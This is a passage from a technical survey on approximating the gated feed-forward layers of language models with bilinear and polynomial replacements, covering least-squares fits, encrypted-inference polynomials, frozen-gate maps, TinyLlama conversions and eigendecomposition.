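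For a single Gaussian, a change of variables called whitening avoids this. Write x = μ + Ly, where LLᵀ = Σ and y is a standard Gaussian vector. Products of different coordinates of y are uncorrelated with each other and with the squares, so the feature covariance matrix is diagonal and one can compute each coefficient separately. Substituting y = L⁻¹(x − μ) then gives a quadratic in x. This method does not work for a mixture of Gaussians. The products remain correlated after whitening because the components still have different means and covariances, even though the mixture as a whole has identity covariance.

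A full quadratic is also hard to store. Llama-3-8B has d = 4,096 and 14,336 neurons per layer, so each feed-forward layer has about 176 million weights. A full quadratic with 4,096 outputs has about 34 billion second-order coefficients, nearly 200 times as many, and would take up 69 gigabytes per layer in 16-bit precision. Belrose and Rigg conclude that degree 2 is the highest they can feasibly compute analytically for inputs with tens of thousands of dimensions.

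The average-Hessian formula avoids the need to write out these coefficients. The second-order part of a gated layer this size needs only two numbers per neuron beyond the existing weights, or 28,672 in total. Computing them requires the mean and variance of each gate pre-activation, the mean of each up value and the covariance between the two, which can all be calculated from μ, Σ and the weights by matrix multiplication. An analyst can then build the interaction matrix for one output direction at a time, as for a bilinear layer.

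Estimating the mean and covariance requires running the model on text. This still takes much less data than a regression on recorded activations, which would need at least 8.4 million different inputs to determine the second-order coefficients of one output.

### Departures from a Gaussian distribution

Normalised inputs cannot be exactly Gaussian, because RMSNorm fixes their length before it applies the learned scales. This alone may matter little, since the length of a standard Gaussian vector with 4,096 coordinates averages about 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7. But if a few directions account for much of the variance, a Gaussian with the same covariance produces vectors of widely varying lengths, most of which the layer would never receive.

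Layer inputs in real transformers have very uneven covariances. Whipp found a condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance across directions) of about 3 × 10⁷ for the inputs to an early GPT-2 feed-forward layer, and *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* gives 10⁷ to 10⁸ as typical of transformer activations. A Gaussian can have any condition number, so these figures are not evidence against the Gaussian assumption. However, whitening is numerically delicate at such condition numbers because it divides by very small standard deviations, which the average-Hessian formula does not do.

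Rare, extreme inputs are a more direct problem. The massive activations in Llama models are far more common than a Gaussian with the same covariance would predict. They also inflate the covariance, so the Gaussian assigns ordinary tokens a wider spread than they have.

Gates that behave like switches also violate the Gaussian assumption. Suppose a SiLU gate's pre-activation is close to 5 for 20% of inputs and close to −5 for the rest. Its mean is −3 and its standard deviation is 4. Under a Gaussian with these values, the least-squares slope is 0.21. The line that best fits the actual inputs has slope 0.5, because it passes through both clusters. Averaging the gate's slope over the actual inputs doesn't help, as it gives 0.18. Stein's lemma holds only for Gaussian variables, so for other distributions the average Hessian generally differs from the Hessian of the least-squares quadratic.

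Cumulants, which generalise the mean and covariance, can measure such departures because those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues track cumulants through networks with random weights to estimate average outputs without running any samples. Their experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide with Gaussian inputs, so they do not show how large the higher-order cumulants are in a trained transformer. When the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive, Belrose and Rigg suggest starting from the analytic fit and adjusting it on samples from the real distribution.

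### Least-squares fits in transformers

Belrose and Rigg proposed applying their quadratic fits to transformers and released code that handles gated layers, but no one appears to have published such an application since their paper came out in February 2025. In their survey of tensor methods for language models, Tarasov and colleagues count only three substantive works on interpretability. Two of these are PolySAE, which adds quadratic and cubic terms to a sparse autoencoder, and TensorLens, which rewrites a whole transformer as a single input-dependent operator, but neither fits a polynomial to a pretrained feed-forward layer.

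In the closest test on real activations, polynomials fitted poorly, though the model was ungated. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, subtracted the best linear map from each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder. On the 10% of tokens where this remainder was largest, the polynomials explained at most 26% of its variance in the last layer and 6% in another late layer, where higher degrees made the fit worse on held-out tokens. Sorting the tokens into clusters and fitting each cluster separately did not help. The main exception was the paragraph break, for which a cubic explained 45% of the variance in the last layer.

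Balogh attributes the failure to neurons that act as switches. In the last layer, one neuron was active for 0.4% of the tokens on which the layer was closest to linear, but for 81% of those on which it was furthest from linear. However, the test was hard for polynomials because it used only the 50 leading principal components of the input and selected tokens that a linear map described poorly. A full quadratic of the original input could explain more, and the share of the layer's total variance explained would be higher because that total includes the linear part.

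Linear least-squares fits have been used in transformers for longer, and their accuracy varies widely. Among the larger models tested in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replacing a single layer with a linear fit raised perplexity by 0.4% to 3.7% in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was 1.9% for the best layer and 513% for the first.

The choice of text may matter less than these differences between layers. Whipp repeated the linear fits for GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. The share of variance explained differed from that on Wikipedia text by only 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and by about 20 points in the worst case. This shows that a layer is about equally linear on all three texts. Whipp fitted a new map for each text, so the results don't show whether a map fitted on one would work on another.

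## Higher-degree and input-dependent replacements for the gate

The linear-gate approximation omits the odd part of the layer. The best quadratic fit recovers only some of it, because the only odd terms in a quadratic function are linear. To recover the rest, an analyst can use a gate polynomial of higher degree or let the replacement depend on the input. A higher degree means giving up the eigendecomposition, while an input-dependent replacement keeps the linear algebra but has a different matrix for every input.

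### The cubic term

The next term in the layer's Taylor series is ¼W_d((W_g x)² ⊙ W_u x). Along an output direction u, it equals

C(x) = ¼Σₙ cₙ(w_g,n·x)²(w_u,n·x), with cₙ = u·w_d,n

A cubic form in d variables has d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 coefficients. At Llama-3-8B's width of 4,096, that is 11.5 billion for a single output direction, compared with 8.4 million for the interaction matrix. The full fourth-order tensor for all 4,096 outputs would take about 94 terabytes in 16-bit precision. The only practical way to store it is in factored form, as the three weight matrices the layer already has.

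The second difficulty is that a cubic form, unlike a symmetric matrix, generally has no orthogonal eigendecomposition, meaning that it can't be written as a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢ·x)³ with perpendicular vᵢ. A single neuron with w_g = (1, 0) and w_u = (0, 1) is a counterexample, since its cubic term is proportional to x₁²x₂. If we put a fixed vector in one of a cubic form's three slots for x, we get a quadratic form, which has a symmetric matrix. If the orthogonal decomposition existed, all these matrices would share the eigenvectors vᵢ. But putting (1, 0) in a slot gives a matrix with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), while putting (0, 1) there gives one with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

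One can still look for the unit vectors that maximize the cubic form. For x₁²x₂ they are (0.82, 0.58) and (−0.82, 0.58), which are about 109° apart. Unlike the eigenvectors of Q, they are not independent components whose contributions add up to the output.

Some useful quantities remain easy to compute. If p and q are feature directions with strengths a and b, the coefficient of a²b in the cubic term is

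¼Σₙ cₙ[(w_g,n·p)²(w_u,n·q) + 2(w_g,n·p)(w_g,n·q)(w_u,n·p)]

This requires only dot products with the weights. An analyst can also fill one slot with a feature direction v and study the resulting matrix:

K(v) = ¼Σₙ cₙ[(w_u,n·v)w_g,n w_g,nᵀ + (w_g,n·v)(w_g,n w_u,nᵀ + w_u,n w_g,nᵀ)]

If one ignores terms beyond the cubic, the presence of v with strength s changes the quadratic form for the other features from ½Q to ½Q + sK(v). K(v) is a symmetric matrix, so its eigenvectors show which interactions v strengthens or weakens. The cubic term also distinguishes x from −x, which Q cannot do.

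All these quantities describe the layer only where the gate pre-activations are small, because SiLU's quadratic term does harm beyond |z| ≈ 3.83.

### Quadratic gates fitted over an interval

Any gate of the form a + z/2 + bz² produces the same kind of cubic layer, plus a linear part:

aW_d W_u x + ½W_d(W_g x ⊙ W_u x) + bW_d((W_g x)² ⊙ W_u x)

The Taylor series sets a = 0 and b = 0.25. For z between −5 and 5, a = 0.235 and b = 0.099 give the smallest worst-case error. That error is 0.235, compared with 2.47 for z/2 alone and 3.78 for the Taylor version.

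An approximation with a small worst-case error can still fit some neurons poorly. The table shows the fraction of variance unexplained for one SwiGLU neuron whose gate pre-activation and up value are independent with mean zero, and whose gate pre-activation is normal.

| Standard deviation of z | z/2 | Taylor, z/2 + z²/4 | Quadratic fitted on ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 30% | 4% | 8% |
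| 2 | 43% | 48% | 2% |
| 3 | 47% | 159% | 6% |

The Taylor version works very well for neurons that stay near zero but does more harm than good for those that range widely. The fitted quadratic has the opposite problem because it outputs 0.235 at z = 0, where SiLU outputs 0. For a neuron that rarely leaves that region, this error is larger than the one the fit corrects. Choosing a and b separately for each neuron would solve this without changing the layer's structure, but the analyst would need to know each neuron's range.

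### Higher degrees in encrypted inference

The best evidence on polynomial gates in large models comes from work on homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a model on data it cannot read. The usual encryption scheme supports only addition and multiplication, so researchers have to replace every gate with a polynomial.

Earlier researchers trained their models to make this easier. *PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 polynomial transformer with 100 million parameters used an extra training loss that penalised wide input ranges, and it extends the approach to a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Such training changes the weights, so the resulting polynomials describe a different model from the original.

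Li and colleagues' SPA method leaves the weights unchanged. It keeps z/2 exactly and approximates only the gate's even remainder, which for SiLU is (z/2)tanh(z/2), with a polynomial in z². They rescale z² to run from −1 to 1, write the polynomial as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, and choose the coefficients that minimise the largest error over a set of points. They then raise the degree until the error falls below 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 for the versions they call fast, balanced and accurate, respectively. The table gives the degree in z, with the largest measured error in brackets.

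| Gate and interval | Fast | Balanced | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, ±5 | 6 (0.02) | 14 (0.0002) | 22 (0.000002) |
| SiLU, ±20 | 30 (0.009) | 46 (0.0007) | 62 (0.00006) |
| GELU, ±5 | 14 (0.001) | 22 (0.000007) | 22 (0.000007) |
| GELU, ±20 | 46 (0.005) | 62 (0.0004) | 78 (0.00002) |

The fast SiLU polynomial on ±5 misses its target of 0.01. The degrees are also somewhat higher than necessary, because the search raised them in steps of 8 on the narrow interval and 16 on the wide one.

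An error formula in the paper's appendix explains the SiLU figures. When the polynomial's highest power is z²ᵏ, the smallest possible worst-case error on ±R is close to

R²/(R² + π²)·ρᵏ, with ρ = (√(R² + π²) − π)/(√(R² + π²) + π)

For k = 3 and R = 5 this gives 0.0204, and the measured error is 0.0205. The π comes from SiLU's nearest poles, at ±iπ, which also limit where its Taylor series converges. A fitted polynomial can reach any accuracy on any interval, but because of the poles, its error falls slowly with degree when the interval is wide. Each additional power of z² divides the error by 3.3 on ±5 and by only 1.4 on ±20. For wide intervals, the degree needed grows in proportion to R and is roughly (R/π)·ln(1/error).

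Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, used one SiLU polynomial per layer of Llama-3-8B. Each polynomial had to cover the largest gate pre-activation observed in its layer, plus a 20% margin. The average degree was 64 for an error of 0.0002 and 23 for an error of 0.02. By the formula, these degrees correspond to intervals of roughly ±20. Park, Park and colleagues, in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, also list large activations as a reason for needing higher degrees.

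These degrees show that SiLU is far from both linear and quadratic over the ranges that Llama's gates cover, but they don't show how nonlinear the gate is for a typical input. Encrypted inference has to work for every input, so one extreme value sets the interval for a whole group of neurons. A polynomial can be very inaccurate outside its interval. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) illustrates this with GELU approximations that are precise between −3 and 3 but diverge rapidly outside that range. For interpretability, a large error on a rare input may be acceptable, so a lower degree might be enough.

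Li and colleagues replaced every gate in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the polynomial for ±5, ±20 or a wider interval depending on the neuron.

| | Original | Fast | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 12.17 | 12.63 | 12.18 |
| Perplexity on web text | 18.38 | 18.90 | 18.39 |
| Accuracy on four multiple-choice tests | 63.3% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Answers changed on one of them, MMLU | – | 11.6% | 1.6% |

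The balanced version is nearly indistinguishable from the original. The fast version loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, but it changes more than a tenth of the answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The results for Gemma-4-E2B are harder to interpret. The balanced polynomials raised perplexity by about 0.2% relative to exact GELU gates, while the fast ones lowered it by about 3%. The model's perplexity on raw text was already very high (211 on Wikipedia), so the drop is weak evidence that the coarser gate is better.

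Between −5 and 5, the largest error of z/2 is about 120 times that of the fast SiLU polynomial, which already raised Llama's perplexity by 3–4%. This suggests that replacing every gate with z/2 would considerably damage the model. The comparison is rough because the fast polynomial's error is spread over the whole interval, whereas z/2 is most accurate near zero.

High-degree polynomials are of little use for weight analysis. A degree-6 gate makes the layer a degree-7 polynomial in x. At a width of 4,096, the highest-degree part alone has about 4 × 10²¹ coefficients per output. An analyst can still use the factored form to compute the coefficient for a few chosen features, but cannot search the whole tensor for the important ones.

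### Freezing the gate for one input

Fixing the gate's output at its value for one input x* turns the layer into a linear map:

A(x*) = W_d diag(SiLU(W_g x*))W_u

At x*, the product A(x*)x* is exactly the layer's output. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends this idea to a whole transformer by also freezing the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step. The model's final output vector is then a sum with one term for each token in the prompt, and each term is a matrix multiplied by that token's input vector. The method obtains these matrices by differentiating the model with the frozen quantities treated as constants. It needs no training and leaves the output unchanged.

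The relative error of the reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The paper shows results for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the largest being Qwen 3 14B. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, for models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. The error shrinks as precision increases, as one would expect if it came only from rounding.

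The matrices have very low effective rank, and many of their leading singular vectors correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading singular vectors in Qwen 3 14B's later layers decode to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit".

The tiny error confirms the calculation, but it is not evidence that the matrices describe how the model works. For any input x* and output y, the matrix yx*ᵀ/‖x*‖² also maps x* exactly to y, yet it contains no other information about the model. The information in an input-specific map therefore depends on which values are frozen. For example, the neuron SiLU(x₁)x₂ outputs 8.57 at the input (3, 3). Freezing the gate gives the map 2.86x₂, which attributes the output entirely to x₂, while freezing the up value and the sigmoid gives 2.86x₁, which is equally exact but attributes the output entirely to x₁.

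The frozen-gate map also doesn't hold at other inputs. At (2, 3), it still gives 8.57, but the neuron's true output is 5.28. At (−3, −3), the map gives −8.57 and the neuron 0.43. A ReLU network without gating is linear within each region of its input space, so one matrix can apply to many inputs. SiLU's output changes continuously with the input, so the frozen matrix does too. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* calls this "pointwise" linearity and notes that the matrices can be extremely different for nearby inputs.

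Some evidence suggests that a frozen matrix can be useful on inputs other than the one it was computed from. In the paper's pilot examples with three models, a matrix was computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, and its output was mixed into the processing of unrelated prompts. The models' continuations then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. These examples, one per model, show that the matrix can carry a concept into a new context, but not that it approximates the model's computation there.

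For a SwiGLU layer, one can freeze less and keep the product of the gate and up projections. Fixing only the factor sigmoid(W_g x*) gives a bilinear layer that is exact at x*. Its interaction matrix along u is

Q(x*) = ½Σₙ cₙ·sigmoid(w_g,n·x*)(w_g,n w_u,nᵀ + w_u,n w_g,nᵀ)

This matrix is symmetric, so it has orthogonal eigenvectors, and it treats the gate and up rows equally. It is still specific to one input. The average of Q(x*) and Q(−x*) is always ½Q, the matrix of the linear-gate approximation, because the two sigmoids for each neuron add up to 1.

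### Accuracy, validity and linear algebra

The replacements differ in how accurate they are, which inputs they cover and what linear algebra they allow.

| Replacement for SiLU(z) | Accuracy | Inputs covered | Analysis along one output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| z/2 | Even part exact, odd part missing | All | Orthogonal eigenvectors |
| Quadratic polynomial | Good if fitted to the neuron's range | Those within the range | Eigenvectors only after fixing one input direction |
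| Polynomial of degree 6 or more | As good as required | Those within the range | Individual coefficients |
| z times a frozen sigmoid | Exact | One | Orthogonal eigenvectors |
| Frozen gate output | Exact | One | Linear map |

A better fitting method cannot remove this trade-off. Eigendecomposition requires one fixed matrix per output direction, which makes the replacement at most quadratic in x, even with linear and constant terms. Its error therefore cannot be smaller than that of the least-squares quadratic. In the earlier example of a neuron with 70% negative gate values and a standard deviation of 2, that minimum error was 47% of the variance.

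However, an analyst could check the global matrix Q by computing the input-specific matrices Q(x*) for a sample of real inputs and comparing their leading eigenvectors with those of Q. If the same directions kept appearing, they would describe the original layer better than the approximation's overall error suggests. If the directions changed from input to input, the eigenvectors of Q would mainly describe an average that the layer rarely computes.

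## Training the gate away

Fixed-weight approximations keep the pretrained model's weights but introduce some error. The alternative is to make the gate linear and train the model further until it works well again. This makes the feed-forward layers exactly bilinear but changes their weights.

### Lowering β to zero

Swish_β is SiLU at β = 1 and z/2 at β = 0, so setting β to zero without changing the weights gives the linear-gate approximation. At large β the function behaves like ReLU, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out. A GeGLU model can start from β = 1.702, where Swish_β differs from GELU by at most about 0.02.

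For fixed weights, lowering β removes only the layer's odd part, which comes from the second term in

Swish_β(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(βz/2)

The table shows how much of this term remains, relative to its size at β = 1.

| β | z = ±1 | z = ±3 | z = ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 16% | 46% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some neurons therefore do not change gradually, even when β decreases steadily. A gate that is usually near ±10 hardly changes during the first half of the schedule, and nearly half of its change comes in the last tenth.

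### Two experiments on TinyLlama

Both published conversions used TinyLlama-1.1B, a 22-layer SwiGLU model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. *Weight-based Decomposition* trained it on about 105 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text, using a single GPU. One run set β to zero at the start, and another lowered it linearly from 1 to 0 over the course of training. Both ended at the same loss. The paper also continued training from a β = 0 checkpoint, up to 500 million tokens.

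TinyLlama's pretraining data differed from FineWeb, so further training could improve the model on FineWeb even with its gate intact. A baseline run measured this improvement by training the original model on 105 million tokens.

| Model | FineWeb tokens | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no further training | 0 | – | 2.559 |
| Original gate | 105 million | 2.199 | 2.294 |
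| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.310 | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.222 | 2.354 |

The bilinear model has a lower loss than the untouched original, but only because it has adapted to FineWeb. At equal training, its loss is 0.156 higher than the baseline's, which corresponds to a 17% higher perplexity. After the bilinear model has trained on 500 million tokens, the gap is 0.060. The baseline had trained on far fewer tokens, but its loss had levelled off, while the bilinear model's was still falling.

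Pearce and colleagues later ran a better-controlled version with 400 million tokens. They lowered β linearly to zero over the first 120 million and trained the resulting bilinear model on the other 280 million. They also trained a baseline for the same amount, with β fixed at 1. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the baseline's, which is a 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. They only had enough computing power to try this one schedule, and they expect a better schedule and longer training to reduce the gap further.

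The abrupt and gradual runs did equally well, which is a little surprising. In *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned a recall task with the help of a removable attention prior. Removing the prior gradually left models with 73% accuracy, while removing it abruptly, at the step where the gradual schedule ended, left them with 29%. Those models were still learning the task, whereas TinyLlama had finished pretraining, which may explain the difference. Equal loss also doesn't mean that the two TinyLlama runs arrived at the same weights.

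### The loss before retraining

The abrupt run's loss before its first update would directly measure how well the linear-gate approximation works in a whole pretrained model. *Weight-based Decomposition* plots the training curve but does not give this value in its text or its table of losses.

A related intervention suggests that it was high. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) took ten pretrained gated models, including TinyLlama, and set the gate output to zero wherever the pre-activation z was negative, without retraining. All ten models broke, with losses between 3.9 and 13.3, although this changes a SiLU output by at most 0.28. Replacing SiLU with z/2 changes the output by more than that whenever z is below about −1.1, and it also halves the output of gates with large positive z. In the middle layers of these models, 62–83% of gates were closed (z ≤ 0).

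This does not prove that setting β to zero breaks TinyLlama, because errors from different neurons could partly cancel. If it does break the model, training on 105 million tokens, 0.0035% of the number used in pretraining, repaired most of the damage.

### Bilinear models trained from scratch

The remaining gap of 0.05 could come from too little retraining or from a limit of bilinear layers themselves. Models trained without a gate function from the start help distinguish between these explanations.

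In the earliest comparison, *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports a perplexity of 61 for a bilinear convolutional network on a large news dataset, about 20 points worse than the same kind of network with sigmoid gates. A purely linear network did worse still, at 115. In Shazeer's transformers, the bilinear layer's loss was only 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's.

Pearce and colleagues compared three gates in six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories.

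| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's loss. This advantage almost disappeared at equal training time, though Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code could change this.

These gaps of 0.012 and 0.016 are much smaller than the 0.05 to 0.16 in the TinyLlama experiments. The results in *Weight-based Decomposition* do not fully support its conclusion that fine-tuning achieves the loss expected of a pretrained bilinear model. More likely, the converted models had not finished recovering.

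However, losses on different datasets are hard to compare. On TinyStories, a 1.2% difference in loss was worth 6% of the training data. *Training nGPT* estimates that a 1% difference could be worth 20–25% of pretraining in its much larger models. It also found that SwiGLU's advantage over squared ReLU grew with model size. If its advantage over bilinear layers also grows, the results from small models understate how much worse larger models would be with bilinear layers.

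Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to attention in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replacing the usual softmax pattern with the entrywise product of two linear patterns. A transformer built from such attention and bilinear feed-forward layers is almost entirely a polynomial in its input. They trained a two-layer model with bilinear attention on the Pile, a large text collection, to test a method for comparing models. They see mounting evidence that polynomial models can be "in the same league" as the state of the art, but acknowledge that developers would have no incentive to adopt them at scale if they cannot match standard architectures.

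### Carrying findings over to SwiGLU models

Researchers might learn how SwiGLU models work by studying bilinear transformers, even if developers never adopt them. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers differ only in the gate function. In both, a neuron can add its output column to the residual stream with either a positive or a negative sign, so it can represent two mutually exclusive features. Both layers' outputs can also grow with the square of the input, and the two reach similar losses.

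Models with similar formulas and losses can use their gates differently. In the larger models that Ge and colleagues trained, gate pre-activations above 0.88 were about as common with the gate that falls back to zero as with SwiGLU. But they accounted for only 9% of the summed squares of the gate-up products, compared with 55% with SwiGLU.

A second objection is that a bilinear layer without biases has no odd part, so it cannot respond linearly to a feature as a SwiGLU layer can. Pearce and colleagues found that this matters in some toy tasks. Adding biases provides a linear term, but training often failed to use it.

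There is a way around the restriction when inputs have a non-zero mean. Write x = k + y, where k is the mean input and y the deviation from it. Along an output direction with interaction matrix Q, the bilinear output is then

xᵀQx = kᵀQk + 2kᵀQy + yᵀQy

and the middle term is linear in y. A bilinear model can therefore use k as a substitute for a bias. A SwiGLU model can also get linear responses from the curvature of its gate, so a circuit that depends on k in a bilinear model may have no counterpart in a SwiGLU model.

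The mathematical relation between the layers does not establish that findings from a bilinear model will hold in a SwiGLU model. guydar's guarantee about strong directions applies only to two layers with the same weights, and separately trained models have different weights. Replacing softmax attention adds another difference between the models. General methods are therefore more likely to transfer than particular circuits, which researchers would have to look for again in the SwiGLU model.

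### What a converted model explains

A converted model starts from the original's weights, but retraining changes them. Its eigenvectors describe its own layers exactly, but they may not describe the original model. *Weight-based Decomposition* warns that the process "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict", and suggests using the bilinear model as well as studying it, in which case there is no need to explain the original.

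Dam and Gopalakrishnan provide direct evidence that changing a gate can remove a mechanism and still leave a working language model. They studied why adjacent layers of gated models partly cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream. Many neurons have an output column that points roughly along their up row. Such a neuron amplifies the direction it reads when its gate is open, but subtracts a little of that direction when the gate is closed, because SiLU is then slightly negative. Over thousands of neurons, these small subtractions add up and shrink most directions that the layer reads.

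They then gradually removed the negative side of the gate from two pretrained models during 249 million tokens of further training, and also trained control models with the gate unchanged. The cosine between adjacent layers' contributions is negative when those contributions cancel each other.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine before training | −0.184 | −0.222 |
| Cosine after training, gate unchanged | −0.170 | −0.181 |
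| Cosine after training, negative side removed | +0.021 | +0.148 |
| Extra loss from removal | 0.165 | 0.341 |

The cancellation disappeared and did not return by other means during the last 118 million tokens, when the negative side was completely absent. Three Qwen runs agreed closely, while the Llama result comes from a single run. The models still had extra loss, so they had not fully recovered, and longer training might have restored the mechanism. But equal loss would not have guaranteed its return. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained 51-million-parameter models from scratch, those without the negative side had practically the same loss as SwiGLU models (3.439 and 3.441) but only 32% of the shrinking effect.

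Lowering β to zero increases the negative output of closed gates instead of removing it. At z = −2, the output becomes about four times larger. The derivative of a bilinear layer is linear in x, so its average over many inputs equals its value at the mean input k. A converted layer can therefore shrink directions on average only through k, whereas the original can also do so through the curvature of its gate. Conversion probably alters the mechanism, but no one appears to have measured this in the converted TinyLlama.

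TinyLlama would not be the best model for that test, because its adjacent layers cancel only weakly, with a cosine no stronger than −0.052. It may also have been easier to convert than a model that relies more on its closed gates, such as Llama-3.2-1B.

### Comparing the two models

Similar loss is weak evidence of similar mechanisms. For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then taught it to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The rule worked on 96% of attempts, and the model still classified 81% of ordinary test images correctly. Comparing its outputs on ordinary images before and after the change barely revealed the hidden rule.

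Their own measure, tensor similarity, detected the change more clearly and needed no images containing the diamond. It is the cosine between two models' weight tensors, computed after removing the parts that don't affect the output. A value of 1 means one model computes a positive multiple of the other's function. The method requires polynomial models, so it cannot compare a converted TinyLlama directly with the SwiGLU original.

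It could, however, compare each converted layer with the linear-gate approximation of the corresponding original layer, since both are bilinear. In its simplest form, the inner product of two such layers is

⟨B, B′⟩ = ½Σₙₘ (w_d,n·w′_d,m)[(w_g,n·w′_g,m)(w_u,n·w′_u,m) + (w_g,n·w′_u,m)(w_u,n·w′_g,m)]

where primes mark the converted weights, and n and m run over the neurons of the two layers. Dividing by √(⟨B, B⟩⟨B′, B′⟩) gives the cosine. The normalisation scales should be folded into the weights first. TinyLlama has 5,632 neurons per layer, so the sum has about 32 million terms, which is easy to compute.

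A low cosine would mean that retraining had substantially changed the even part of the layer, so the converted model's eigenvectors would be a poor guide to the original. A high cosine would mean that the even part had survived, but it would not measure changes to the odd part, which neither bilinear layer contains. The baseline trained with its gate intact would show how much of the change came from ordinary training on new text.

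A more demanding test is to run the original model on real text, feed each layer's inputs to the corresponding converted layer, and measure the fraction of variance in the original layer's output that the converted layer leaves unexplained. If the converted layer fitted better than the linear-gate approximation, retraining would have acted partly as a least-squares fit. If it fitted badly but the converted model still performed well, changes elsewhere in the model would have compensated.

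The most direct test of an eigenvector is to remove that direction from the input to both the original layer and the converted layer, then check whether the two models' predictions change in the same way on the same tokens. Removing random directions would serve as a control. No such comparison appears to have been published for TinyLlama.

### Larger models

It also appears that no one has published a bilinear conversion of a language model larger than TinyLlama-1.1B. The computation required does not alone explain this, since converting an 8-billion-parameter model with the same 400 million tokens would take only about seven times as much, though a larger model might need more tokens to recover.

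Researchers have replaced the gates of larger models with ReLU-based ones to make their activations sparse. *Turbo Sparse* (2024) did this for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B and trained them on 150 billion tokens, 375 times as many as in the longer controlled TinyLlama experiment. Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined two ReLU conversions of Llama-2-7B, which still worked as language models but had only 11% of the original's shrinking effect, although differences in training may have contributed. These conversions show that models of this size can adapt to a new gate function. But they are only indirect evidence about a conversion to z/2, because ReLU still shuts the gate when z is negative, while z/2 never shuts it.

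## Eigendecomposition of the approximated layer

An analyst can decompose the linear-gate approximation of a pretrained layer into eigenvectors without any training. For a chosen output direction, the result is a weighted sum of squares, each depending on a single input direction. Most of the evidence that these directions are meaningful comes from bilinear models, where the decomposition is exact. The published results for Llama weights cover a few unusual output coordinates.

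### The procedure at Llama scale

Each feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 inputs and 11,008 neurons, according to *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024). After folding the normalisation scales into the gate and up projections, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an output direction u, a vector with 4,096 entries.
2. Compute cₙ = u·w_d,n for every neuron, which measures how far its output column points along u. These numbers form the vector c = W_dᵀu, and Λ is the diagonal matrix that contains them.
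3. Form the matrix ½Q = ¼(W_gᵀΛW_u + W_uᵀΛW_g).
4. Diagonalise this 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to obtain perpendicular unit eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ.

The approximation's output along u is then

½xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Directions with positive eigenvalues push the output along u, and those with negative eigenvalues push it along −u. There are no cross terms, so the contributions add. Keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best rank-k approximation of the matrix. Papers on bilinear layers decompose Q rather than ½Q, which doubles the eigenvalues but leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

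The third step needs only one matrix product, about 185 billion multiplications, because the second product is the transpose of the first. A modern graphics processor can form and diagonalise the matrix in seconds. Repeating this for every output coordinate in all 32 layers would take 131,072 decompositions, so a way of finding interesting directions with less computation is useful.

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, give formulas for the size of an interaction matrix that avoid building it. Combined, they amount to

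‖Q‖² = cᵀNc, with N = ½[(W_gW_gᵀ ⊙ W_uW_uᵀ) + (W_gW_uᵀ ⊙ W_uW_gᵀ)]

where ‖Q‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Q, which equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. N has one row and one column per neuron, or about 121 million entries, and is the same for every output direction. An analyst can therefore compute it once per layer, rank many output directions by ‖Q‖, and diagonalise only the matrices that stand out.

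### The two-input neuron

For the neuron with output SiLU(x₁)x₂, the linear-gate approximation is ½x₁x₂, and its matrix has ¼ in both off-diagonal places and zeros on the diagonal. The eigenvalues are ¼ along (1, 1) and −¼ along (1, −1):

½x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ¼[(x₁ − x₂)/√2]²

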